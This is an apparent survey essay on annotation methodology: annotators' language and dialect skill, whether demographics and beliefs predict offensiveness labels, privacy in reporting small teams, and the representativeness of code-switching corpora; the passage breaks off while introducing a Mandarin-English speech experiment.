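The experiment is good evidence that annotators don't always need to be native speakers. For ordinary text in a standard language, a few intermediate learners with a dictionary can produce labels nearly as good as native speakers'. This matters most where native speakers are hard to find, and Yoo and colleagues give the example of Irish, which has about 73,000 daily speakers and more than a million learners.

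Learners with a dictionary took 6.9 minutes to label ten items and native speakers took 4.1, so a project that pays both groups the same hourly rate would pay about 70% more per label from learners.

Yoo and colleagues also removed texts that might be toxic or controversial from their experiment, and they warn that tasks requiring more background knowledge may give different results. So their findings don't justify hiring language learners to label hate speech, slang or jokes.

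### Native and non-native users of English

*Native Design Bias* studies writing, although the researchers call its 124 participants annotators. Participants received an incomplete chatbot prompt and the answer the chatbot should give, then filled in the missing text. For example, they might see a rating from 1 to 5 and write a food review to match. The researchers then tested whether chatbots answered native speakers' prompts more accurately than non-native speakers' prompts.

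Participants were grouped by the native language they reported, and none took a language test. Most rated their English at C1 or C2. The two groups therefore differ in reported native language but may differ little in English skill.

Native speakers took an average of 2.07 minutes per example, while non-native speakers took 3.27, which is 58% longer. The researchers report only averages, so a few people who left the page open could account for part of the gap. Non-native speakers also wrote longer summaries of news articles (66 words against 59), which takes more time.

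Non-native speakers took longer, but about 83% of their prompts were valid, compared with about 84% for native speakers. These are averages of the researchers' figures for each native language, and they count the ten people who named English together with another language as native speakers. The researchers rejected prompts that were off-topic, gave away the answer, broke the format or showed that the participant had misunderstood the task. In an annotation project, a flat fee per item would therefore pay non-native speakers less per hour for work of similar validity.

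The chatbots, since replaced by newer models, differed only slightly in accuracy between the groups on questions with one correct answer. GPT-4o scored 94% on native speakers' prompts and 93% on the others. On the food reviews, it did worse with native speakers (77% against 84%), often predicting a higher rating than the writer intended. The researchers suspect cultural differences explain this.

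In the paraphrasing task, which is more relevant to corpus building, native speakers reworded sentences freely, while non-native speakers mostly swapped in synonyms and kept the original structure. A paraphrase corpus written only by non-native speakers might therefore have less varied sentence structure. Checking each sentence for correctness would not reveal this, because both kinds of answer are valid.

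### Entailment labels from non-native readers

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, 21 people, most of them not native speakers of English, labelled 225 pairs of a photo caption and a statement. They then judged the same statements against the photos themselves. The researchers consider the annotators' English sufficient on three grounds:

- Three earlier studies support self-ratings as an approximation of actual skill.
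- Most annotators reported learning English early and rated themselves highly.
- Annotators could look up words they didn't know.

Self-rating is the weakest safeguard. One of the three studies, Li and Zhang's meta-analysis, found only a moderate correlation between self-ratings and test scores. Another, from 1999, is about ratings of speaking, but these annotators had to read. Permission to look up words is a better safeguard, though it only helps when annotators notice that they don't know a word. For example, annotators who think "ratchet" is only a tool won't look it up.

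A stronger reason to trust these labels is that the texts are simple. A typical caption is "Two large black dogs are snarling at each other", which an intermediate reader can understand. The learners in *Rethinking Annotation* also did no better on entailment at higher proficiency levels, although that experiment was small.

If annotators had disagreed because some misread the captions, replacing the captions with photos should have increased agreement. Instead, all five annotators agreed on 105 of the 225 items with captions and on only 92 with photos. This is only a partial check, because the statements were still in English and the photos were ambiguous in other ways, such as whether the snarling dogs are pit bulls.

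The researchers suggest comparing these results with those of native speakers in future work. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to accept the labels for simple captions, but not to cite the project as evidence that readers who rate their own language skill can judge entailment in contracts or news.

### Knowing the language but not the dialect

The main risk with native speakers is that they may not know the variety used in the texts. Mona Diab, for example, tells of a failed hate speech detector whose annotators spoke only Moroccan Arabic.

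The word *zamel* is a common slur in Morocco, but in Yemen it means a type of singing, so a Moroccan annotator could mark a Yemeni music fan's post as abuse.

However, Diab's story is an anecdote from a keynote talk, which Doğruöz and colleagues retell in a few sentences. They don't give the number of errors, say how they were found, or report a comparison with annotators who knew the other dialects. The system may also have had other faults. The story is a good reason to investigate dialect, but it doesn't show how much dialect matters.

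#### Agreement falls as text becomes more dialectal

Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, used existing corpora to test whether how dialectal a text is affects annotator agreement. They used software to score sentences from 0 (Modern Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), sorted the texts into ten bands by score, and calculated how often all annotators agreed within each band.

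Twelve of the label sets examined were for tasks such as sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and stance. In eight of these, agreement fell clearly as the text became more dialectal. For three other sets, annotators had to name the dialect, and they agreed more on strongly dialectal sentences, presumably because these contain more clues.

The annotators' own dialects were unknown, so Keleg and colleagues could not compare people who spoke a text's dialect with people who didn't. Dialectal posts also tend to be more personal, and their tone may be harder for anyone to judge. The results are consistent with annotators struggling with unfamiliar dialects, but don't prove that they did.

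The decline was most consistent among texts that the majority labelled as neutral, not sarcastic or not offensive, which supports this explanation. An annotator has to understand all of a comment to call it harmless, but may need to recognise only one familiar insult to call it offensive. One comment contained the Standard Arabic for "you insect", and all three annotators marked it as hate speech, which they could have done without understanding the rest. High agreement on offensive posts is therefore weak evidence that the annotators understood them.

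#### Direct tests with hate speech and sarcasm

Keleg and colleagues cite earlier work on hate speech in which annotators were more lenient towards posts in their own dialect. Annotators living in Morocco and specialists from each of ten Arab countries judged whether Facebook posts from those countries were hateful. The annotators in Morocco agreed with the specialists most often on Moroccan posts (87%). They were more lenient with these posts than with posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia.

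This supports matching annotators to dialects, but Moroccan posts may also have been easier to judge, since the Moroccan specialists agreed with one another more often (92%) than those for any other country. Annotators were stricter with posts from other countries, possibly because they misunderstood them or gave outsiders less benefit of the doubt.

In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) had 22 native Arabic speakers judge whether 1,400 texts were sarcastic, with five judgments per text, and recorded each annotator's own dialect. They compared the answers with labels that they say came from the people who wrote the texts. Writers' own labels are a better answer key than a vote among other annotators, who may all have missed the sarcasm. However, Keleg and colleagues describe the 1,200 non-sarcastic texts as tweets from an older corpus,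 so the writers may have labelled only the other 200.

The table gives each group's F1 score for finding sarcasm. Maghrebi dialects are spoken in north-west Africa, including Morocco, and Levantine dialects are spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories.

| Annotators' dialect (number) | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts | Standard Arabic texts |
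|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect or on dialects they know, and they recommend hiring native speakers of each dialect. The table only weakly supports this, since no group did clearly best on its own dialect. Levantine speakers did slightly better than Egyptians on Egyptian texts, and Egyptians did slightly better than Levantine speakers on Levantine texts.

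Scores in different columns aren't comparable because the columns contain different shares of sarcastic texts. Sarcastic texts made up 39% of the Maghrebi texts but only 3% of those in Standard Arabic, so someone who answered "sarcastic" every time would score 0.56 on the Maghrebi texts and 0.06 on the Standard Arabic ones. Maghrebi speakers got their highest score on Maghrebi texts, but that alone doesn't show that they judged those texts best.

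The study could easily have missed a real effect because it had only one Gulf speaker and only ten of the Gulf texts were sarcastic. The Egyptian texts are also a poor test of dialect knowledge, since 21 of the 22 annotators said they knew that dialect.

Whether annotators can recognise a dialect may be more informative than which dialect they grew up with. Levantine speakers scored 0.70 on the Egyptian texts whose dialect they had identified correctly and 0.46 on the rest. There were exceptions in other groups. Texts with an obvious dialect may also simply be easier to read.

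Egyptian annotators mistook more than half of the Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi texts for Egyptian. A project therefore can't rely on annotators to skip posts they don't understand, because they may not realise that a post is in another dialect.

#### What corpus builders do about dialect

*Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic corpora of abusive language, found that many papers describe annotators as native speakers of Arabic without naming their dialects. Papers that do name a dialect usually describe a corpus in a single dialect, where matching annotators to texts is simplest.

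Keleg and colleagues propose a cheaper method than matching every text to native speakers of its dialect. Any Arabic speaker can label texts close to Standard Arabic, and only strongly dialectal texts need native speakers of that dialect. This is sensible, since software also identifies the dialect of strongly dialectal texts more accurately. The method doesn't settle who should label the texts in between, where their annotators agreed least about the dialect.

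*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a corpus of 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The researchers note that existing Arabic corpora rarely match annotators to dialect in this way. The design suits the study of disagreement within a community, but because no outsiders labelled the comments, it can't show how much worse the labels would have been without matching. Having three annotators from another dialect label a few hundred comments would have answered that with little extra work.

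#### African American English

The same problem can arise within one country. African American English is a variety of American English with its own vocabulary and grammar, and annotators who don't know it may mistake a friendly post for an abusive one. Keleg and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues as evidence that having speakers of another variety label posts contributes to racial bias in toxicity labels. Doğruöz and colleagues cite the same study for a link between annotators' toxicity ratings and their backgrounds and beliefs.

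A biased label could come from misunderstanding or from attitude. Testing annotators on the dialect would remove some misunderstandings but leave attitudes unchanged. Asking annotators to restate each post in their own words before rating it could separate the two causes. If someone restates a friendly insult correctly and still rates it as toxic, misunderstanding didn't cause the label.

### Which tasks tolerate limited skill

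The evidence is thin, but it supports different requirements for different tasks:

| Task | Evidence | Sensible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Marking names in standard text | Basic learners scored 8.0 out of 10, native speakers 9.0 | Basic to intermediate reading, with a dictionary |
| Sentiment of plain reviews; simple reading comprehension | Big improvement from basic to intermediate, little after that | Intermediate reading, shown by a test |
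| Entailment between simple sentences | No improvement with level among learners | Intermediate reading and very clear guidelines |
| Writing paraphrases | Non-native speakers stayed closer to the original | Advanced writing, with some native speakers in the group |
| Sarcasm and offence in dialect | Agreement often falls as text becomes more dialectal; annotators in Morocco judged hate speech most accurately in Moroccan posts; a small sarcasm test gave mixed results | Good knowledge of that dialect, tested on similar posts |

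The evidence in the last row is mixed, but the case for caution is strongest there because one word can determine the meaning of a whole post. Researchers who follow the advice unnecessarily lose some recruiting time, but those who wrongly ignore it may publish a corpus that labels harmless posts as abuse.

None of these experiments tested annotators on text that mixes two languages, such as Spanish and English. Code-switched tweets are probably closer to dialect sarcasm than to film reviews, since they are informal, full of slang and tied to a place. It would be risky to assume that an intermediate reader of Spanish can label tweets from Miami based on the learner experiment. Testing this would require a few hundred tweets, a reading test in each language, and annotators from Miami and elsewhere who label the same posts.

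## How annotators' age, gender and other background affect labels

Poor language skill can make a label wrong, but people who understand a comment equally well can still disagree about whether it is offensive. One reason to report characteristics such as age and gender is that they may predict how people label, in which case a corpus labelled by pensioners could differ from one labelled by students. Readers may also want to know who labelled a corpus, even if other people would have given the same answers.

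Most studies of whether background predicts labels use offensive or toxic language, where a link seems likeliest.

### Earlier results, 2017 to 2023

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Ten crowdworkers had judged each comment on a five-option scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". On average, women's toxicity scores were 0.043 points lower than men's, which is about 1% of the range if the options are one point apart. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha 0.468 against 0.494).

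Binns and colleagues then trained classifiers on men's labels and on women's labels. Tested against women's labels, the classifiers trained on men's labels caught 42% of the toxic comments and those trained on women's labels caught 43%. Tested against men's labels, they caught 46% and 47%. The classifiers therefore matched men's labels somewhat better, whichever gender's labels they were trained on. These figures suggest that the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic, and they were about equally good at leaving alone the comments that men or women found harmless. Binns and colleagues instead conclude that the classifiers wrongly flagged more comments that women found inoffensive.

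Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, did a similar experiment with labels for personal attacks from the same Wikipedia project. For each characteristic, they chose comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. They trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels and scored them against a mixture of both groups' labels:

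| Labels from... | F1 | Labels from... | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.829 | Women | 0.838 | 0.83 |
| Native English speakers | 0.816 | Non-native speakers | 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Under 30 | 0.863 | Over 30 | 0.883 | 0.00000001 |
| High school or less | 0.873 | More than high school | 0.839 | 0.0000001 |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that annotators' age, education and first language affect labels and that gender doesn't. The tiny p-value for age can mislead, because the gap is only two F1 points. The test compares two sets of 20 classifiers, so training more classifiers would lower the p-value without widening the gap.

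The results of these two studies on gender are closer than Doğruöz and colleagues suggest when they cite them as opposing in a discussion of who should prepare code-switching data. In both, classifiers trained on men's labels performed almost identically to those trained on women's, and women agreed with one another less than men did. Binns and colleagues also compared the scores men and women gave, and had so many ratings that even a 1% difference was statistically significant.

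#### Beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked about beliefs as well as identity. In the first part of their study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people, and then answered questions about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly each characteristic is related to how racist people found those five posts. Sap and colleagues report the gender gap as 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17.

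| Characteristic | Correlation with "racist" rating | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 28% |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 19% |
| Being a woman | about 0.17 | 3% |
| Being Black rather than white | not significant | – |

Beliefs therefore predicted ratings much better than gender or race did. Some of this is close to circular, because people rarely call a post racist if they agree with it. The scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, denial that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal".

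Conservative annotators tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less toxic than other annotators did, but posts in African American English as more toxic. Adding a fixed amount to every conservative's ratings would therefore not correct for the difference.

#### A sample that matched the US population

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific, in samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. For the offensiveness task, 262 of them each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did, and people aged 60–64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

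Pei and Jurgens also found differences in reading comprehension, where people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on F1 than people who had only finished high school. Because the questions have right answers, this is a difference in accuracy rather than opinion. Researchers concerned about it should test annotators' reading, since a degree is only a proxy.

### Fifty ratings from one strict person

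Pei and Jurgens's statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the offensiveness analysis and gave each annotator their own baseline. If one strict woman of 62 rates 50 comments, the first model treats her as 50 separate pieces of evidence about people in their sixties. The second model treats her mostly as one person. These are some of the results:

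| Group | Compared with | Difference | Standard error, old model | Standard error, new model | p-value, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | Asian annotators | +0.19 | 0.045 | 0.160 | 0.24 |
| Aged 25–29 | Over 65 | −0.30 | 0.045 | 0.159 | 0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 | Over 65 | +0.19 | 0.051 | 0.180 | 0.29 |

The estimated differences hardly changed, but their standard errors more than tripled, and none of the previously significant effects remained significant. Even with 13,036 ratings, 262 people are too few to tell whether age and race have an effect. A study that recruits a few dozen annotators and reports a highly significant group difference may have made the same mistake.

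### Group averages and individual people

Even a real difference between groups may say almost nothing about a particular annotator. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people rate the same comment for offensiveness (the numbers are invented):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Older people | 8 | 22 | 30 | 27 | 13 | 3.15 |

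The older group finds the comment more offensive on average, by about as much as Black and Asian annotators differed in Pei and Jurgens's data. But the groups' ratings overlap almost entirely, since 95 people in each group could be paired with someone in the other who gave the same rating. In a random pair of one older and one younger person, the older person gives the higher rating 42% of the time, the younger person does 35% of the time, and they give the same rating 23% of the time. Someone guessing a person's group from their rating would be right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

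The ecological fallacy is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of each of its members. Here it would mean expecting a particular older annotator to be strict, or "correcting" her ratings downwards because of her age.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps a model predict their labels. Using 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 Americans, they built three versions of a model. The first learned each person's habits from that person's own labels. The second also had a shared component for each group, such as women or people aged 25–34. The third was the same as the second, except that the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random.

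The three versions had F1 scores of 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women. No difference was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and grouping annotators by their real attributes was no more useful than grouping them at random.

The test was demanding because the model already had at least some of each person's labels. Knowing that someone is 60 may add nothing once their other ratings show that they are strict, but it may still help a little when the model has no ratings from that person. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that they looked at one characteristic at a time, that all the annotators lived in the United States, and that the comments were not chosen to be about the groups being compared.

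### What studies from 2026 conclude

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each socio-demographic characteristic could explain in three corpora. The maximum was 6.2% in a corpus with annotators from several countries, and 1.7% and 2.6% in the other two. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more or less often than two people from different groups. For comparison, the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

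Wang and colleagues also asked language models to predict labels with and without the annotator's profile. The profile gave little consistent help with individual labels, but it did help with averages across many annotators. Their explanation is that personal quirks cancel out in an average. If each person's rating differs from the expected one by random noise with variance σ², the noise in an average of n people has variance

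σ² / n

The difference between the groups doesn't shrink in this way. In the invented example, the gap of 0.15 is useless for judging one person, but if 1,000 people from each group rated the comment, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A website that removed comments with an average rating above 3.1 would delete this one if older people rated it, but not if younger people did.

Part of the models' improvement on averages may be an artefact. Without profiles, a model gets the same input for every annotator and may give nearly the same yes or no each time, so its average tends to be too close to 0% or 100%. Adding profiles makes the answers vary, which could reduce the error even if the profiles contain little information about people's opinions.

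Maurer and colleagues analysed four English corpora of harmful language and found few differences between demographic groups across all comments. Groups differed more often on certain kinds of comment. In Pei and Jurgens's data, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In a corpus with annotators in many countries, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

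Some of these patterns are unreliable. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of that last corpus into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another corpus, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to misspellings, slang and foreign characters. But such comments had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

*P1SCO* (2026), which examines how people label the social side of online comments, found that men, people under 25 and US nationals tended to attach more labels to each example. Men and women also chose different labels, and the difference was clearer on Reddit and YouTube than on Instagram. The extra labels may reflect a habit of ticking more boxes as much as a different reading of the comments.

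*Beyond Consensus* concludes that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. So gender is a poor predictor of how someone will label verbs. It predicts how they will judge comments about women somewhat better, but still weakly.

### Why three annotators cannot show a group effect

Many corpora have only two or three annotators, yet researchers sometimes compare them by gender or other background. Suppose two women and a man label the same comments, and the man gives lower ratings. The reason may be his gender, or he may be lenient, tired or the only one who grew up with the slang. With only one man on the team, researchers cannot separate these explanations.

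Maurer and colleagues' standard error for the difference between men and women implies that individual annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. If men on average rate 0.2 points lower than women, the man in a team of one man and two women would still rate higher than the women's average about 39% of the time. Researchers would need around 140 men and 140 women to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

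A team of three young men can't reveal anything about age or gender, however many comments they label and however well they agree.

### Reporting who was asked

The make-up of a small annotation team is still worth reporting, because it shows which groups were left out. If three men in their twenties decided which comments are sexist, a reader knows that no woman was asked, though not whether women would have disagreed. The reader can then treat the labels as those men's judgment, or have some women relabel a sample.

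For *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) had five people from Prolific label each of 498 conversations from banned Reddit forums. Many of their published examples concern American politics and celebrities, such as Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Demi Lovato. According to their appendix, nearly all the annotators were British, and only one entry in 405 gives the United States as the country of birth. This doesn't make the labels wrong, but it matters to readers who want to know what Americans find offensive.

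When a corpus doesn't describe its annotators, people have to guess who they were. The comments Pei and Jurgens used already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. Those scores correlated at 0.66 with the ratings of their white annotators, but only at about 0.4 with those of their Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that white people probably did most of the earlier scoring.

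The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because averages over more people are less noisy. Each comment had 8.7 ratings, so a typical one would have had about six from white annotators and one from a Black annotator. The correlation between an average of n ratings and the average of a very large group is

√(n·ρ / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

where ρ is the agreement between single annotators. With ρ at 0.29, the agreement in this study, the formula gives 0.84 for six people and 0.54 for one. Even if Black and white annotators had identical views, the correlation for Black annotators would drop to about 0.66 × 0.54 / 0.84, or 0.42. That is almost exactly what Pei and Jurgens found. A sentence about the original annotators would have settled the matter.

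In code-switching research, the make-up of the team can also affect the data before anyone labels it. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a project in rural India that failed to record natural speech, partly because women were reserved with male data collectors. Another researcher, recording Moroccan men in the Netherlands, hired a male assistant to put them at ease.

### Privacy in a small team

Demographic details that are harmless in a group of 1,484 annotators can identify someone in a group of three. If a paper describes its only Nepali annotator as "a woman of 31 studying at our university", her classmates will know who she is. The risk is most serious when researchers also publish each annotator's labels, as they did for all four corpora in Maurer and colleagues' study. Anyone who recognises her could then look up which jokes about migrants she found acceptable.

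Kunilovskaya and colleagues want authors to report more, but warn that this "should not pressure authors to collect sensitive personal data" where it is unnecessary, unsafe or unethical. They describe their own 12 coders only by career stage: two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six PhD students and two master's students. Readers would probably have learned little from age and gender about how someone codes a methods section. Even with only career stage reported, someone who knows the research groups could probably name the professors.

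Teams have several ways to say something useful without describing individuals:

- **Ranges.** "Aged 20 to 35" says nearly as much as three exact ages. It works badly when one annotator is much older than the rest, since the top of the range is then that person's age.
- **Pooled figures.** A paper can give totals for each characteristic separately, such as "two women and one man; two from Nepal and one from India". A table with one row per person lets readers combine the details and pick people out.
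- **Free text.** People can describe themselves in their own words, which avoids forcing them into categories that don't fit. Analysis becomes harder. In one corpus that allowed several answers, Maurer and colleagues found a person listed as Buddhist, Christian and atheist, and they dropped annotators with more than one religion. Unusual wording can also identify its author, so researchers should group the answers before publishing them.
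- **The right to decline.** Pei and Jurgens explained why they were asking and offered a "prefer not to disclose" option, and over 95% of people filled in the questionnaire. When people could skip the questions in the Wikipedia project, 15.8% of the workers in Binns and colleagues' data gave no gender or chose "other". Al Kuwatly and colleagues had details for only 2,190 of 4,053 workers. A paper should say how many people declined, because they may differ from those who answered.

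Declining to answer is harder in a small team, where the person asking may be the annotator's supervisor. Someone outside the project could collect the answers and pass on only the totals. It also helps to ask after the labelling, as Pei and Jurgens did, because annotators then have less reason to invent answers to get the work.

Here is an invented description for a team of three:

> Two women and one man, aged 20 to 35, labelled the comments. Two are from Nepal and one is from India. They gave these details after the labelling and approved this wording. We did not ask about religion or politics. The published files contain the labels under random codes, with no personal details attached.

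People who know the team may still work out who the annotators are, but they will have more trouble finding out who assigned which labels.

### What recruitment platforms supply

Platforms such as Prolific keep profiles of their participants and pass some of the answers to researchers. This saves time, but the data can be untidy. Barbarestani and colleagues publish the profile data of their annotators as percentages, which fit a total of 405 entries, so that 0.25% is one entry. These are some of the values:

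| Field | Value | Share | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | United Kingdom | 99.75% | 404 |
| Nationality | CONSENT_REVOKED | 0.25% | 1 |
| Student status | DATA_EXPIRED | 16.79% | 68 |
| Employment | DATA_EXPIRED | 20.49% | 83 |
| Age | 120–130 | 0.25% | 1 |

"CONSENT_REVOKED" presumably means that the person withdrew permission to share their profile. "DATA_EXPIRED" probably marks answers too old to rely on, since facts such as whether someone is a student can change. So for about a fifth of the entries, it is unknown whether the annotator had a job.

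The age of 120 listed for an annotator of Reddit comments must be an error. The age table is one of the few without a row for revoked consent, so the software most likely turned the missing age of the person who withdrew into a very large number. The employment figures add up to 114%. "Not in paid work (e.g. homemaker)" and "Retired or disabled" are both 14.32%, and without one of them the total is 100%. They look like a single category that a program split at a comma.

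These slips affect few people and probably none of the labels, but they show why researchers should check a platform's fields before publishing them. A "not available: 1" row would cover the person who withdrew, and a similar row could cover the expired answers. Profiles also use the platform's categories, and people who filled them in to find work may not expect their answers to appear in a paper. Pei and Jurgens also had Prolific's data, but they asked participants again so that people could agree to share the information and describe themselves as they wished.

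## When labels can stand for how a community uses its language

Even a full description of a corpus's annotators covers only those few people, but most readers want the labels to hold for others too. If three Egyptians mark a comment as an insult, a company that filters Egyptian comments needs to know whether Egyptians in general would find it insulting.

Linguists call this the problem of representativeness. Biber (1993), excerpted in Lancaster University's *Corpus representativeness and balance*, defines it as how far a sample includes "the full range of variability in a population". For a corpus, this covers the kinds of text people produce and the linguistic features in them, such as how often a construction occurs.

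Biber argues that sample size matters less than defining the population and then finding a sampling frame, which is a list of its members to draw from. The compilers of the LOB corpus defined their population as the English texts printed in the United Kingdom in 1961, and they drew the books from an index to the national bibliography. No such index exists for conversations, or for tweets that mix Spanish and English, so the makers of code-switching corpora can rarely draw a random sample.

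Biber wrote about texts, but a labelled corpus also depends on a sample of people, the annotators. A project could have a perfect selection of Egyptian comments and still have three annotators who judge them differently from most Egyptians.

### Four premises

To get from "these annotators called it an insult" to "this community would take it as an insult", a reader has to accept four premises:

| Premise | What a reader needs in order to check it |
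|---|---|
| The texts come from the community's own use of its language | Who produced them, where, and how the researchers chose them |
| The annotators understand the varieties in the texts | Each annotator's languages and dialect, and some measure of skill |
| The annotators' judgments match the community's | The annotators' backgrounds, and ideally labels from many more people |
| Merging the labels does not erase real differences | Each annotator's separate labels |

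When a paper leaves out its annotators' backgrounds, readers can't check whether the annotators understood the texts or whether they judge as the community does. Most of the social media studies that Doğruöz and colleagues reviewed don't report the annotators' language background, so their readers mostly have to take both on trust. Readers can still check where the texts came from, if the paper describes it. With each annotator's separate labels, they can also see where annotators disagreed, but they can't tell whether the disagreement follows dialect, age or nothing in particular.

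#### Texts from the community's own use

A corpus of real speech can still misrepresent how a community talks. For *SEAME*, a corpus of mixed Mandarin and English speech, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2010) recorded 120 hours of interviews and conversations and kept about 30, choosing only utterances that contain both languages. An hour of conversation yielded about ten minutes of such speech, so anyone who used the corpus to estimate how much of the speakers' conversation mixes languages within a sentence would get a figure about six times too high.

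Other researchers have language models write the mixed text. Winata and colleagues had models rewrite English quiz questions in mixed language, and Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o insert Korean noun phrases into English prompts and English noun phrases into Korean prompts. Native speakers can judge whether such sentences sound natural, but their ratings don't show that anyone in the community would have written them. Oh and colleagues first looked at 335 real conversations between Korean-English users and chatbots, which makes their prompts more plausible than purely invented ones.

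Researchers also have to decide which community they mean. Atkins, Clear and Ostler, in another paper that Lancaster University reprints in part, distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive. A Moroccan's comment under an Egyptian video probably has a mostly Egyptian audience. A dialect label for that comment concerns the writer, but an offence label may concern the readers.

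#### Annotators who understand the texts

*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a test of how well language models handle Arabic dialects, lists each annotator's native dialect, country of residence, age band and gender. The researchers write that all the annotators are native Arabic speakers and that each worked on their own dialect or that of a country where they had lived for 13 to 24 years.

According to the list, all three annotators for the Saudi part are native speakers of Syrian Arabic who live in Syria. The only annotator for the Emirati part is a native speaker of Palestinian Arabic who lives in the Emirates. Someone who spent 13 years in Saudi Arabia may know the dialect very well, but a reader who wants to use the Saudi part as a sample of how Saudis speak has reason to ask a few Saudis to check it. If the annotators had been described only as "native speakers of Arabic", the reader would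 have had no such reason. That description was equally true of the Moroccan annotators in Mona Diab's story.

#### Judgments that match the community's

*What Majority Labels Hide*, the corpus of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments labelled for sexism, used stricter criteria for choosing annotators. Its first pilot screened people only by where they lived, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. One of these participants turned out to have a different nationality. After that, annotators had to be citizens of the target country who were born there and still lived there.

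This clearly defines who is in the population, as Biber recommends. It also leaves out, for example, Moroccans in Paris, who may watch and comment on the same videos.

Even annotators from the same country differed a lot. One Moroccan annotator labeled 33.2% of the comments sexist, while another labeled 55.3% of the same comments sexist. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, since all nine annotators in the project got at least 95% of the hidden test items right, though those items were clear cases. Each country's team had two men and one woman, all between 20 and 31. Three people are too few to show which of them is closest to the average Moroccan. Treating the one woman's labels as the view of Moroccan women would be the ecological fallacy in reverse, because it infers a group's view from one person's.

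#### Merging the labels

The three annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments in that corpus. In a file with only majority labels, readers can't distinguish the 16.1% of comments that only one annotator found sexist from the 41.6% that none did.

Merging causes a further problem when there are few annotators. Suppose 40% of a community would call a certain comment an insult, so most people would not. If researchers draw annotators at random from that community and take a majority vote, the vote can still come out as "insult":

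| Annotators | Chance that the majority says "insult" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators, and add that most datasets have far fewer.

More annotators make the majority label more reliable, but it still doesn't show a 40% minority unless the corpus also includes the share of annotators who chose each label. Unanimity among three annotators is also weak evidence of consensus in a community. If 20% of the community objects to a comment, three random members will all call it harmless about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

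Dropping disputed items hides differences in much the same way. Oh and colleagues kept only prompts for which at least two annotators agreed on the language a user would expect in the reply. They also turned requests such as "Write an essay about..." into questions, because annotators in a pilot reacted to whether the word for "essay" was in English or Korean, and agreement was low. The remaining prompts have a clear expected reply language, which suits a test of chatbots, but real bilingual users also send prompts where it is unclear.

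### An experiment on two Mandarin-English corpora

Doğruöz and colleagues tested whether speech from one place can represent speech from another. They used SEAME and a newer corpus, ASCEND, which an earlier survey had grouped together as Mandarin-English code-switching. They took a speech recognition model already trained on either Mandarin or English recordings, trained it further on one corpus, and tested it on both.

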